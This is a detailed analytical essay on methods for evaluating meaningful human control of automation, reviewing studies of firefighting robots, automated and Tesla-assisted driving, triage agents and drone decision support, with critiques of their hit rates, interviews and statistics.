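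Unfair decisions raise the same difficulty. Langer and colleagues point out that anyone studying how well people detect unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness. That choice can change an overseer's hit rate even when her decisions stay the same. Suppose hiring software accepts a smaller share of women than of men because it favours a qualification that more men have. An overseer who lets this pass has missed an error if the standard requires equal shares, but she may have been right if it requires only equal treatment of equally qualified applicants.

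### What the firefighting experiment counted

In the 2025 experiment, Verhagen and colleagues tried their method with 72 participants, mostly young and highly educated people from their university and personal contacts, who supervised simulated firefighting robots. The cautious robot handed people every decision with a predicted moral sensitivity above 3.5, while the more autonomous one handed over only those above 5.0. People should therefore have taken back the decisions between 4.2 and 5.0 from the more autonomous robot.

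Participants took back only about 27% of these decisions on average, though this varied widely between participants (the standard deviation was about 30 percentage points). The researchers conclude that people struggled to act on their responsibility. This may be right, but the low hit rate could also have other explanations.

A miss in this experiment was not necessarily a bad decision. All the misses lay between 4.2 and 5.0, where the standard is least certain. Someone who was comfortable with a robot deciding at 4.6 had no reason to intervene, even if the average survey participant would have. When the researchers asked people why they had not intervened, most said they trusted the robot and found it competent, predictable and ethical. They had some grounds for this, as the robots followed firefighting guidelines where possible and most participants rescued every victim.

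The experiment also did not include the error that the method was designed to catch, in which the robot rates a sensitive situation as harmless. The same models guided the robot and scored the participants' responses, and the robot displayed its rating of each situation. Participants had to decide whether a displayed rating was too high for a robot, rather than discover that a situation was more sensitive than the robot had rated it. That task is easier in one way but more subjective.

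The cautious robot never kept a decision rated above 3.5, so its supervisors had nothing to miss and their hit rate was undefined (zero divided by zero). The researchers instead scored the share of correct responses, counting needless interventions as errors. Under this rule, a participant who never changed who made a decision would have got a perfect interaction score with the cautious robot. This may partly explain why interaction rarely held down the control score for that robot (about 1% of cases, compared with 19% for the more autonomous one).

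One finding shows why it helps to separate sensitivity from response bias. Participants took back more decisions when the robot explained the potential consequences of each option. With the more autonomous robot, the increase was larger for sensitive decisions (those rated above 4.1), whereas greater eagerness alone should have produced a similar increase for harmless and sensitive decisions. People who received other explanations or none showed no such trend. This suggests the explanation helped people distinguish between decisions as well as making them more willing to act, though the researchers did not calculate d′.

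### Drivers who face silent failures

Liu and He (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, describe two ways an automated car can fail silently. It may not detect a hazard, or its planned path may conflict with the hazard. In a simulator study with 48 drivers, they investigated how augmented-reality displays affect how drivers take over in such cases.

The difference between detection and planning failures matters when evaluators choose which errors to stage. If a display marks every road user the car has detected, a driver can notice that a motorcyclist has no mark. The same display would not necessarily help if the car had detected the motorcyclist but planned a bad path. The hit rate for one kind of failure may therefore be a poor guide to the hit rate for the other, even with the same drivers in the same car.

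Drivers often do not correct silent failures. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) reviews earlier work, including a study in which 75% of participants could not keep the car in its lane when the automation switched off without warning. The review concludes that paying attention to the road is not enough for a timely and adequate response.

*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a study with 32 drivers. When the automation reached its limits in a bend, all 32 cars moved into the oncoming lane. In a second scenario, the car braked for no reason, and 25 of the 32 drivers failed to override it by pressing the accelerator. Half of the drivers had received information about the system similar to that in real car manuals, so at least nine of the 25 who failed were informed drivers.

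According to *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*, the backup driver in the fatal Uber crash of 2018 was watching television on her phone. An evaluator would record a miss for her and for each of the 32 drivers in the bend. But when every driver fails, the most likely explanation is that the situation demands more than people can do, so a hit rate of 0% is better evidence about the car than about its drivers. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* argues that anyone who assigns culpability should consider the driver's ability.

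The hit rate still has some use as a measure of control. The focus group's reasoning about overloaded operators implies that the drivers were not in control of their cars in the bend, whoever was to blame. A low hit rate can show that the driver and the car together are failing, but evaluators need other evidence to find out why.

Hit rates would be easier to interpret if evaluators compared how often people avoid the same hazard with and without automation. In the hazard perception study, which made a similar comparison, drivers started their first relevant manoeuvre later, and closer to a collision, when supervising hands-off Level 2 automation than when driving themselves. If 95% of people avoid a hazard when driving manually and 60% when supervising, the automation has probably reduced their control. If both figures are 60%, the hazard is hard to avoid. For the firefighting robot, the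 equivalent baseline would be the hit rate of an operator steering it by remote control. Comparing each hit rate with a baseline from its own domain could also make results from two domains easier to interpret together.

### Counting interventions on the road

In the firefighting simulation, an operator takes back a decision by pressing a button, so a computer can count her interventions. A driver may instead tighten her grip, ease off the accelerator or nudge the wheel, so evaluators have to decide how much steering or braking counts as an intervention. They also have to decide whether braking too late to avoid the motorcycle is a late hit or a miss.

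A driver's correct rejections, the times when the driver correctly does nothing, are even harder to count. A firefighting mission contains a limited number of decisions, but ten minutes of uneventful driving has no natural number of correct rejections. Without that number, evaluators can't calculate a false-alarm rate or d′. They can still calculate the true discovery rate, which requires only counting the interventions and judging whether each was needed.

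Evaluators can solve part of this problem by staging harmless events as well as dangerous ones. George and colleagues included a second motorcycle that never crossed the car's path, so a driver could in principle react to the wrong one. But they also staged a failure in every automated trial and told drivers beforehand that the system might detect objects wrongly and cause collisions. A driver who took over every time without looking at the traffic might have avoided every collision. This design was reasonable for studying how drivers exercise control when automation fails. To estimate how well drivers recognise failures, evaluators would also need trials in which the automation works properly.

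Interventions can also be partly right, which a simple count of hits and misses doesn't show. In an experiment in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, education experts reviewed student work that had been given a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from a human or an AI. The researchers measured how far each expert's revised mark remained from an objective rating. When the wrong score was too harsh, this distance was 22% larger if the score was labelled as an AI's rather than a human's. When the score was too lenient, the label made no statistically detectable difference. An evaluator who staged only lenient errors would have found no sign of deference to the AI, so a test needs errors in every direction that matters.

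### Do needless interventions matter?

Two of the five experts in the focus group thought that misses matter for meaningful human control but false alarms do not. One of them said that an operator who intervenes unnecessarily still retains awareness and responsibility.

The view is plausible for a pharmacist who checks an automated pill dispenser. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* notes that a false alarm may cause a minor disruption, while a miss could lead to a patient getting the wrong medicine. The passage is about an AI system's alarms, but a pharmacist who stops to check a correct pill presumably causes a similar disruption.

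On a motorway, a needless intervention can cause an accident. Drivers interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* worried that other cars would hit them from behind when their automation braked hard for no reason. One described slowing from 80 to about 40 miles an hour almost instantly. A driver who mistakenly brakes that hard creates the same danger, and one who swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there may hit another car. Other false alarms do almost no harm, such as easing off the accelerator for a motorcyclist who turns out to be no threat, so evaluators should record how drastic each intervention was.

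False alarms can also do harm in a fire. Missions in the 2025 simulation lasted at most 15 minutes. If an operator needed 30 seconds for each decision, ten needless interventions would take up a third of that time, and she might miss an error while dealing with them. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can introduce its own errors and biases, and the most demanding form of effective oversight in their framework requires people to leave well-functioning AI alone.

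The experts could reply that all this concerns safety or efficiency, whereas their claim was about control. They would be right about a single intervention, since a driver who brakes for no good reason is controlling the car and is responsible for what happens. But an evaluation shouldn't ignore false alarms, because an operator who overrules the robot every time has a hit rate of 100% and may have understood nothing. Her hits are evidence of understanding only if she intervenes less often when the robot is right than when it is wrong.

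False alarms can also be evidence about the tracing condition, which requires someone to understand the system. A driver who keeps braking for motorcyclists that the car has already detected and is about to avoid may not understand what the car can do, or she may understand it and prefer to be careful. The number of false alarms is the same in both cases, so an evaluator would have to ask her why she braked.

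## Interviews and the feeling of being in control

Hits and misses record what an operator did, and asking her is the obvious way to find out why. Verhagen and colleagues recommend a semi-structured interview after the simulated missions, with prepared main questions and room to follow up on the answers. They use it to rate how well the operator understands her moral responsibility and to find the reasons for her misses. Their claim that interviews can work in all contexts and systems applies only to finding reasons.

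Semi-structured interviews seem easy to use across domains. At Nissan's research centre in Silicon Valley, Stayton, Cefkin and Zhang (2017) interviewed 14 people who had ridden in a simulated self-driving car, and other researchers have used such interviews in medical triage. It is less clear whether people's answers are accurate, and whether feeling in control means the same thing in a hospital as in a car.

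### Finding out why an operator missed errors

Suppose a firefighting operator catches only 4 of 10 staged errors. In one of the six she missed, the robot left a victim in a room filling with smoke and went on looking for the source of the fire. The interviewer replays that moment and asks:

- What did you think was happening here?
- Did you notice that the robot had kept this decision for itself?
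- What did you think could happen to the victim?
- Did you want to step in, and what would you have had to do?

The operator might say that she saw the danger and wanted to take the decision back, but was still reading the robot's last three messages. In that case she was overloaded, and the designers could make the robot send fewer messages. Or she might say that she had plenty of time but mistook the robot's decision for an ordinary choice of route. If she made that mistake through inexperience, she needs training.

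She might also say that the victim never appeared on her screen. In that case, she had no meaningful control over this decision. Neither training nor fewer messages would help her, so the designers would have to fix the display. The hit rate is 40% in all three cases.

Verhagen and colleagues say that overload indicates a lack of control and that inexperience indicates only low control, but they don't explain the difference. The reason may be that the inexperienced operator could have stepped in if she had recognised the problem, while the overloaded one recognised it and still couldn't. But an operator whose fire department never trained her had little chance of recognising the problem, so the interviewer should also ask what training she had.

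Her answer is best treated as a hypothesis. If she blames the messages, evaluators can test this by running more missions in which some operators receive half as many messages and others the original number. If the hit rate rises clearly only for operators who receive fewer messages, overload was probably the cause. If it doesn't, she may have been wrong about her own reasons, but without the interview the evaluators might not have known what to test.

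### Health professionals in a triage simulation

van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, relied mainly on interviews to study control in medicine. Seven health professionals decided whether simulated patients in a pandemic should go to intensive care, to a general ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. Each professional first handled 16 patients alone and then worked with three versions of a software agent, always in the order shown in the table. (One of them missed the second version because of a technical problem.)

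| Version | What the agent does | What the professional does |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Recommends care and estimates chances of survival | Makes every decision |
| Dynamic task allocation | Decides ordinary cases and passes on morally sensitive ones | Decides the sensitive cases and can change the division |
| Supervised autonomy | Makes every decision | Watches without being able to overrule, and can change the agent's values for next time |

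The participants thought aloud while they worked. After each round with an agent, they rated eight statements from 1 to 5, such as "I felt responsible for the well-being of patients", and the interviewer used the ratings to choose follow-up questions. Although the questionnaire is meant to measure experienced control, none of the statements mentions control. Five of the eight mention patients, care or medical guidelines. Verhagen and colleagues suggest measuring a firefighting operator's experienced control in the same way, but they would have to rewrite most of the statements first.

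Participants generally felt in control with the adviser. With dynamic task allocation, most found it hard to keep an overview, partly because the agent could fill beds they needed for their own patients. But all valued being able to overrule the agent. With the autonomous version, they felt neither in control nor responsible for the agent's decisions.

van der Waa and colleagues conclude that people feel more control when they quickly see the effects of what they do. Overruling the agent has an immediate effect, while changing its values only affects later decisions. The conclusion is plausible, but the version with delayed effects was also the one in which participants could not step in, and it always came last. All of them complained about being unable to overrule the agent, so this may have mattered more than the delay. Researchers could separate the two by adding an override to the autonomous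 version.

The participants also made little use of the agent's explanations, mostly because they felt they had no time. One said that reading a single explanation meant missing three other patients. Yet afterwards they all called the explanations useful, so the designers learned that a quicker format was needed only because participants were also asked whether they had read them. Several participants suggested visual explanations.

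The adviser shows how feeling in control can be misleading. When its advice differed from their own opinion, many participants took this as a reason to change their decision, because they assumed the advice represented what doctors in general would do. "All those other doctors probably know best," one of them said. In fact, the researchers had built the advice from the judgments of ten non-experts. The participants still reported adequate control and considered their decisions consistent with their own moral values. Their misunderstanding of where the advice came from matters for tracing.

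People can also have more influence than they feel they have. Before the round with dynamic task allocation, participants stated whether they wanted to prioritise patients by age, profession, gender and family situation. The agent gave each patient 1 point for mild symptoms, 2 for average and 3 for severe, then added or subtracted 0.25 for each stated priority. A patient with at least 2.5 points qualified for intensive care, and one with fewer than 1.5 went home.

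If a participant prioritised women, parents, medical staff and people under 60, a 40-year-old mother who works as a nurse and has average symptoms would score 2 + 4 × 0.25 = 3 and qualify for intensive care. If another participant chose the opposite priorities, the nurse would score 2 − 4 × 0.25 = 1 and go home.

The participants' answers could therefore decide who received a bed, yet none of them felt that they exercised this control. They may have been right, because they probably could not foresee how each answer would affect a particular patient, and influence without understanding does not satisfy the tracing condition. An interviewer could test a participant's foresight by describing the nurse and asking where the agent would send her.

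### What Tesla drivers reported

In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) analysed 99 of 103 interviews with people who had used Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta on real roads. Full Self-Driving Beta was an early-access version that could also make turns and change lanes away from highways. Both are Level 2 systems, so the driver must supervise them. The researchers recruited participants mainly through Tesla groups on social media. The interviews averaged 78 minutes, and participants worked through the questions themselves while the interviewer mostly listened, so as to influence their answers less.

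The interviews come from an earlier project, *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), whose questions included why people used the systems and where they had learned about them. For the tracing condition, Suryana and colleagues used the answers to questions about whether drivers typically:

- keep their hands on the wheel at all times
- are fully attentive and alert at all times
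- stay prepared to take corrective action at all times
- maintain control of the car and responsibility for it

They counted hands and alertness as the driver's knowledge, preparedness as capability, and the last item as moral awareness. They found that drivers did not follow the safety rules consistently and that their confidence varied. They also found that how well the tracing condition was met depended partly on whether drivers were using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving Beta.

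These questions follow Tesla's instructions closely, which makes them a weak test of understanding. A driver can keep both hands on the wheel without knowing what the car can detect. The researchers also chose the driver as the responsible person because Tesla assigns responsibility to drivers. But an evaluation of meaningful human control should test whether drivers can bear that responsibility.

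For the tracking condition, the researchers searched the interviews for passages about four safety features and checked whether each feature worked as Tesla describes it and whether the driver felt safe with it or trusted it. For blind spot monitoring and lane departure avoidance, both were true in more than 80% of passages. The share was lower for automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. The researchers traced failures to technical limits, bad weather and poor infrastructure, and to differences between how well a feature worked and how satisfied drivers were. They found no passage in which a feature fell short of Tesla's description and the driver still felt positive about it.

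An analysis of the same interviews a year earlier had given a different impression. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) examined whether the car accelerated, braked, changed lanes and kept its lane as the driver wanted. The table totals their counts across the four tasks.

| | The car did what the driver wanted | The car did not |
|---|---|---|
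| Driver felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Driver felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |

Whenever drivers felt unsafe, the car had not done what they wanted. Feeling safe was a less reliable sign that the car had done what they wanted, because drivers felt safe in 13 of the 50 cases (26%) in which it had not.

Some of these drivers thought the car made better decisions than they did. One said it moved into a lane that did not look faster, which turned out to be the right choice. Others felt safe because they could easily take over. One of them kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking. That driver seems to have had a good deal of control, whereas someone who defers to the car may have little. Asking drivers why they felt safe would reveal this difference, which a safety rating would not show.

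The two analyses are compatible because one compared the car with Tesla's description and the other compared it with the driver's wishes. They show that evaluators can get different results from the same interviews by applying different standards to the answers. George and colleagues add that the original questions were not designed to measure meaningful human control.

Both analyses also depend on drivers' own accounts of what the car did. In 2024, Suryana and colleagues recommended comparing such accounts with data recorded by the car, since perceived risk can differ considerably from the actual risk of a crash. The drivers were probably not typical either, because they were keen enough to join Tesla groups and Tesla had selected them for the early-access programme partly by their safety scores. Still, many admitted that they did not always follow the rules, so people do not use interviews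 only to present themselves well.

### Feeling responsible for an unavoidable crash

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 274 people on how a support tool affects the sense of responsibility. Participants watched ten videos from a delivery drone. Each time the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all of them. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on the group, it left all six, four, two or only one of the actions available.

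The correct action was always available on the first nine flights, but on the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

People with only one action available felt less responsible than people in any other group. They also felt that they had known less and contributed less to the crash. People with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt. The groups did not differ significantly in how responsible they held the developer, so there was no sign that people with one action blamed the developer instead.

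The tool improved decisions significantly only when it left only one action available. This is awkward for designers, because the version that prevented the most crashes also made people feel least responsible.

Faas and colleagues conclude that people feel responsible as long as they have a meaningful choice. But on the last flight, none of the available actions could have saved the drone. People with several actions to choose from felt more responsible for the crash than the others did, though they were just as unable to prevent it. They seem to have felt this way because they appeared to have a choice, and after nine flights on which their choice did matter, they had reason to believe it was real.

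Faas and colleagues warn that designers might offer "pseudo-choices", options that make no real difference, so that overseers seem to have a choice. An evaluator who only asked overseers how responsible they felt could rate such a design highly. The overseers might even agree that a crash was their fault, which would make them convenient scapegoats.

### How far to trust accounts given afterwards

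All the participants in the drone experiment gave their ratings after a crash, so the experiment cannot show whether a safe landing would have changed their answers. Moens and colleagues report that success tends to raise people's ratings of their own situation awareness, and it could easily raise their ratings of control too. An operator may remember having more control than she had if the victim survived.

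Evaluators can limit the effect of hindsight in a simulation by interviewing operators before they learn how the mission ended. They could also measure the effect by showing operators different endings to the same mission and comparing their accounts. Neither is possible with Tesla drivers who describe past journeys, because they already know how each one ended.

Operators can also be mistaken because they never noticed an error, like the confident supervisors in *Looks Fine to Me*. If an interviewer points out the error, the operator has to come up with a reason on the spot, and "I had too much to read" is an easy one. Thinking aloud, as in the triage study, captures some of the operator's reasons before anyone asks her to justify herself. But talking takes attention, and an overloaded operator has little to spare, so evaluators might do better to compare her account with a recording of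 the mission.

Even an honest and accurate report of a feeling may be weak evidence of control. In the simulator study by George and colleagues, for example, slower reactions to the car's errors were associated with a stronger feeling of control. In a proposition attached to his dissertation, Suryana claims that operators of automated cars will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If this is roughly right, people will tend to feel more responsible in a burning building than on an empty motorway, although the driver is no less responsible for her car. Ratings from the two settings would not be comparable, and a manufacturer could lower its score by making a car that feels safer.

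Researchers also disagree about whether feeling in control is part of meaningful human control. Van der Waa and colleagues treat experienced control as one of three measurable components of meaningful human control, along with compliance with ethical guidelines and compliance with people's moral values. The tracking and tracing conditions do not require anyone to feel in control, though tracing does require someone to understand that they are responsible.

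Evaluators who accept only those two conditions still have a practical reason to ask operators about their feelings. Van der Waa and colleagues argue that people who do not feel responsible for an agent will lack the motivation to control it, and several of their participants lost interest in supervising the autonomous version. An operator who says she doesn't feel responsible may be about to stop checking, regardless of her current hit rate.

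### Designers and managers

Evaluators who interview only operators could conclude that nobody understands a robot when its designer does.

Operators also can't explain choices that other people made. In the triage simulation, the researchers made each priority worth 0.25 points. If they had chosen 0.5, a single priority would have moved a patient with average symptoms from the ward to intensive care. The health professionals could say which patients they wanted to prioritise, but only the researchers could explain why the priorities had this much weight.

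The Tesla studies have a similar gap. In 2025, Suryana and colleagues considered what the manufacturer expected of the car, but they took this from safety standards and Tesla's published descriptions, not from interviews with its engineers. Their 2024 analysis covered only the driver's reasons, though they acknowledged that manufacturers and other road users matter too.

Managers matter because they decide how many robots one operator supervises, how much training she gets and whether overruling a robot counts against her. If the firefighting operator says she had too many messages to read, the interviewer should ask the designer why the robot sends them and the manager why the operator was working alone. It would also help to ask both which errors they expected the robot to make and who they thought would catch them. The designer may have relied on operators to notice errors that the manager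 never knew the robot could make. Both may have reasons to protect themselves, so evaluators should compare their answers with test reports and training records.

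## A driving simulator study of felt and observed control

The Tesla interviews contained drivers' accounts but no record of what the drivers did. George and colleagues collected both in a driving simulator, using the mix of ratings, behaviour and open questions that Verhagen and colleagues had proposed for firefighting. Their study is the most direct attempt to move that method to another domain, though they changed much of it.

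### Two ways to share a steering wheel

The 24 drivers were 23 to 36 years old and came from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology. They wore a virtual-reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. On each drive along a rural two-way road, they overtook nine slower vehicles and met five oncoming ones. The car kept to 50 km/h, and the drivers had no accelerator or brake, so they could only steer.

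The researchers compared two forms of steering automation. With haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel all the time. The driver feels the automation's steering as a push, which she can follow or resist, and the two forces together determine the car's path.

With traded control, the driver and the automation steer one at a time. The driver takes over by applying a torque of more than 0.2 newton metres to the wheel, roughly what a 100-gram weight hung from the rim would produce. The automation then stops steering completely. It gradually resumes once the driver's torque has stayed below that level for more than a second.

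Both forms of automation used the same simple controller, which followed a recorded path. After four practice drives, each participant drove once without automation and then eight times with it, four times with each form in random order. On every automated drive, the recorded path led towards one of two motorcyclists, so there were 192 silent failures in total.

After each automated drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five represented three of the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had proposed. The researchers left out the remaining property, the moral operational design domain, because it was the same for both forms of automation. The other two statements were about safety and trust. At the end of the experiment, participants described in writing when they had and had not felt in control, understood, responsible and so on.

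Meanwhile, the simulator recorded what they did. The main measures were:

- **Reaction time:** the time from the start of the automation's swerve to the driver's first detectable response.
- **Time to collision:** how many seconds remained before the car and the motorcycle would have hit each other if neither had changed course or speed. The researchers used the lowest value during the failure.
- **Steering conflict:** how strongly the driver and the automation pushed in opposite directions.
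- **Maximum steering torque:** the hardest the driver turned the wheel.
- **Takeovers:** how often the driver took control from the automation or pushed against it.

They also measured how often the driver reversed the steering, how jerky the ride was and how far the car strayed from the recorded path. Only reaction time and time to collision concern the failure itself, while the other measures cover the whole drive, including ordinary overtaking.

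### How the two forms of automation compared

George and colleagues expected drivers to be more engaged and to steer more smoothly with haptic shared control. The table shows their eight predictions and the results. Differences are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the value was higher with traded control.

| Measure | Prediction for traded control | Observed difference | p-value |
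|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | longer | +1.33 | < 0.001 |
| Maximum steering torque | higher | +0.57 | < 0.001 |
| Takeovers | fewer | −1.37 | < 0.001 |
| Time to collision | shorter | −0.35 | 0.03 |
| Steering conflict | higher | −0.10 | 0.42 |
| Steering reversals | more | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Jerkiness | higher | −0.10 | 0.36 |
| Distance from recorded path | smaller | −0.10 | 0.48 |

The paper's results table lists the first four predictions as confirmed, but according to the text, time to collision did not differ significantly. A p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence anyway when researchers run eight tests. The other three differences would remain significant even after a strict correction, which requires a p-value below about 0.006.

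Two of those three are hard to interpret, because the researchers defined a reaction differently for each form of automation. A driver counts as having reacted when she gains authority over the steering under traded control, but when her force opposes the automation's under haptic shared control. If she is holding the wheel firmly when the car starts to swerve, her arms may resist before she has seen the motorcyclist, and this would count as a fast reaction.

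Takeover counts have a similar problem. Suppose a driver pushes against the automation three times, half a second apart. With haptic shared control, this counts as three takeovers. With traded control, it probably counts as one, because the automation comes back on only after she has eased off for more than a second. Only maximum steering torque is defined the same way in both.

With haptic shared control, drivers also rated themselves as feeling more in control, understanding the car better, having a stronger sense of working together with it, and feeling safer and more trusting. The researchers made no predictions about these differences and treat them as exploratory.

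Drivers felt more in control with haptic shared control, which is odd because traded control gives the driver full authority after a light push, whereas the haptic automation keeps steering towards the motorcyclist while the driver resists. The written answers suggest an explanation. Participants liked having continuous access to the wheel and being able to override the car easily, and they disliked abrupt takeovers, after which they had to get used to steering again. A driver who suddenly gets full authority may be less able to use it, so the ratings could reflect a real difference in ability.

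### Did the ratings match the behaviour?

The researchers also predicted 15 links between ratings and behaviour. For example, they expected drivers who reacted faster to feel more in control.

| Rating | Measures expected to predict it | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control | Reaction time, maximum torque, steering reversals, jerkiness, time to collision | 0 of 5 |
| The car understood my intentions | Steering conflict, takeovers | 1 of 2 |
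| I understood the car's behaviour | Steering conflict, steering reversals | 0 of 2 |
| The car and I worked towards the same goal | Steering conflict, maximum torque, steering reversals, takeovers | 0 of 4 |
| I felt responsible for the driving | Takeovers, distance from recorded path | 0 of 2 |

To test these links, they fitted one statistical model for each rating:

rating = driver's baseline + b₁ × (reaction time) + … + b₉ × (time in the opposite lane) + c × (form of automation)

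The baseline accounts for people who give high ratings on every drive. Each slope b describes how the rating changes with one measure when the other eight measures and the form of automation stay the same.

The confirmed link, between steering conflict and feeling understood, was modest, with a slope of −0.34 (p = 0.001). When conflict rose by one standard deviation, the rating fell by about a third of a point, or a third of a standard deviation if the ratings were standardised too.

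Drivers felt more in control on drives where they had reacted more slowly, the opposite of the expected relationship. The link was statistically significant (slope +0.24, p = 0.014).

If none of the 15 links existed and the tests were independent, there would be about a 54% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁵) of getting at least one p-value below 0.05. A strict correction for 15 tests would require a p-value below about 0.003. The steering conflict result meets that threshold, but the surprising reaction time result does not, so it needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

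If the slope is real, one explanation is that drivers who feel in control become complacent and react late. Suryana similarly found in the Tesla interviews that drivers with more confidence in the system were less prepared to intervene. George and colleagues doubt this explanation because haptic shared control led to both a stronger feeling of control and faster reactions. However, that result compares the two forms of automation, while the slope describes differences between drives with the same form. Drivers could still become complacent within either form.

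Their alternative explanation is that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which makes the driver more aware of her influence. The model partly accounts for this by holding maximum torque constant, though the maximum may have occurred at another point in the drive. Researchers could test the two explanations by also asking drivers, shortly before the failure, how much in control they feel. If complacency is the cause, a high rating at that point should predict a slow reaction.

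### Feeling understood by a car that cannot adapt

The controller had fixed settings, so it could not learn about the driver. Participants still felt better understood when there was less steering conflict. George and colleagues conclude that designers may be able to create this feeling by tuning the steering forces, without making the car any more responsive to the driver.

This result is useful for designing cars that are pleasant to drive, but it is a problem for evaluators because a manufacturer could raise its rating just by making the steering softer. The rating was supposed to indicate that the driver and the car have matching models, but the car in this experiment had no model of the driver.

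Low conflict is not necessarily good either, since it can mean that the car is steering as the driver wants or that she is letting it steer into the motorcyclist. The measure also covers the whole drive, so much of the conflict may have come from ordinary disagreements, such as when to return to the lane after overtaking.

### Felt responsibility

Ratings of responsibility were fairly high for both forms of automation and did not differ significantly between them. The researchers had told participants that they remained fully responsible for what the car did. George and colleagues think this instruction was enough to make drivers accept responsibility, even where the system's limits may have made it hard to fulfil. Participants may also have just repeated what they had been told.

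The written answers show more variation than the ratings. One participant felt less responsible because the car could finish a manoeuvre unaided, and also when the haptic forces pushed towards certain moves. Another felt less responsible with traded control because they had no physical contact with the steering. People felt more responsible in critical moments such as overtaking, and when they distrusted the automation. These differences could easily cancel out in an average.

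Neither takeovers nor the distance from the recorded path predicted how responsible drivers felt. In his dissertation, Suryana concludes from simulator experiments that behavioural data can capture aspects of tracking, but that "tracing cannot be inferred from behaviour alone". His conclusion about tracing is probably right, but the lack of correlations is weak evidence for it. The study had only 24 drivers, so it could have missed a real link, and feeling responsible is only part of what tracing requires. A better reason is that tracing depends on what someone understands, which a record of steering forces does not contain.

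### How far the results can be trusted

Most participants were students or academics, and many had little experience with automated cars. They also spent too little time with the automation to develop habits, whereas a real driver may supervise the same car for years.

The lack of brakes matters more in this scenario, because many drivers who see their car heading for a motorcyclist would brake. By fixing the speed, the researchers isolated the interaction through the steering wheel, but they also removed part of the driver's control over the outcome. One participant gave this as a reason for feeling less in control.

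The exploratory results need particular caution. Seven ratings and nine measures give 63 slopes. The researchers had predicted 15 of these, which leaves 48 without a prediction. They then fitted separate models for each form of automation. If those models contained the same measures, they add 126 slopes, bringing the total without a prediction to 174. About nine of these would be significant by chance alone. The paper describes 13 as possible links, so most of them may be due to chance. George and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests, to avoid missing anything, and they present the results as ideas for future experiments.

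Two coders analysed the written answers and judged whether each of 57 factors was present. They agreed on 38, or 67%. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was −0.20, meaning they agreed less often than chance would predict. Kappa exaggerates the disagreement here because both coders marked more than 80% of the factors as present, so chance alone would produce about 72% agreement. Gwet's AC1, a measure better suited to such lopsided data, was 0.54, which is still modest. The coders then discussed their disagreements and settled on 47 factors. The list is a reasonable source of hypotheses, but another pair of coders might have produced a different one.

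As of early October 2026, no other research group appears to have cited or repeated the study, which is not surprising for a paper from May. Suryana's dissertation covers the simulator work, but he is one of the study's two lead authors, so it is not independent confirmation.

### What changed from the firefighting method

| Firefighting method | Driving study | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Several simulated missions | Eight automated drives | Kept |
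| Operator's own report of felt control | Ratings after each drive | Kept and extended |
| Interview after the missions | Written open questions | Kept in a simpler form |
| Hit rate and true discovery rate | Reaction time, time to collision, steering torque and other measures | Replaced |
| One traceability score from four aspects | Separate ratings based on three of the four properties | Replaced |
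| SAGAT questions about the surroundings and the robot | Only the driver's rating of her own understanding | Dropped |
| Compliance with firefighting guidelines | No equivalent | Dropped |

Continuous steering made some of these changes necessary. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both steer throughout, so the driver never takes a decision back as the firefighting operator does. The researchers had to define takeovers by a threshold of force, and with a lower threshold, more small movements would have counted as takeovers.

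The researchers could still have calculated a hit rate for the 192 failures, but it would have been less informative than the continuous measures. A driver who steers away with three seconds to spare and one who does so with 0.3 seconds both score a hit, despite their very different times to collision. Because the drivers expected errors, the hit rate might also have been close to 100% for both forms of automation.

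The study left out the awareness questions, so it has no objective test of understanding. A driver who wrongly believes that the car has detected the motorcyclist could still rate her understanding of the car 10 out of 10. Pausing to ask questions is more disruptive in a steering task, because the driver loses the feel of the wheel and has to find it again, but the researchers could have added a few separate drives just for the questions.

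The written questions also provide less information than the interviews Verhagen and colleagues had in mind. After all nine drives, participants chose which situations to describe, and nobody could ask a follow-up question. If a driver reacted very late on her fifth drive, the researchers might not find out why.

George and colleagues see two advantages over the firefighting method. Their simulator is more realistic than a simple computer game with separate decisions, and their ratings cover tracking as well as tracing. The physical task is more realistic, but the driving scenario is morally simpler than the firefighting one.

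The second claim is only partly right. For the ratings related to tracking, drivers judged whether the car understood their intentions and shared their goal, but an intention is not always a good moral reason. A car that helped an impatient driver squeeze past a motorcyclist might score very well. The study also considered only the driver, although the motorcyclist's safety is presumably the most important reason for the car to track.

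### A procedure for other tasks

George and colleagues turned their approach into a six-step procedure for designing similar experiments. They expect it to be useful beyond cars, in fields such as aviation, robotics and healthcare, but have not tried it there. The right-hand columns of the table are an assessment of what researchers could reuse.

| Step | Reusable | To be redone for each task |
|---|---|---|
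| 1. Find a scenario in which the operator's reasons may conflict with the automation's | The idea of staging a conflict | The scenario |
| 2. Identify the relevant properties of meaningful human control | The list of four properties | The choice among them |
| 3. Decide which perceptions to ask about | Most of the seven statements, after small changes | Statements about anything specific to the task |
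| 4. Choose objective measures that should be linked to those perceptions | Very little | The measures, their thresholds and the predictions |
| 5. Run the experiment and analyse the data | The type of statistical model | The number of participants and trials |
| 6. If necessary, revise the measures and questions in light of the written answers | The whole step | The revisions themselves |

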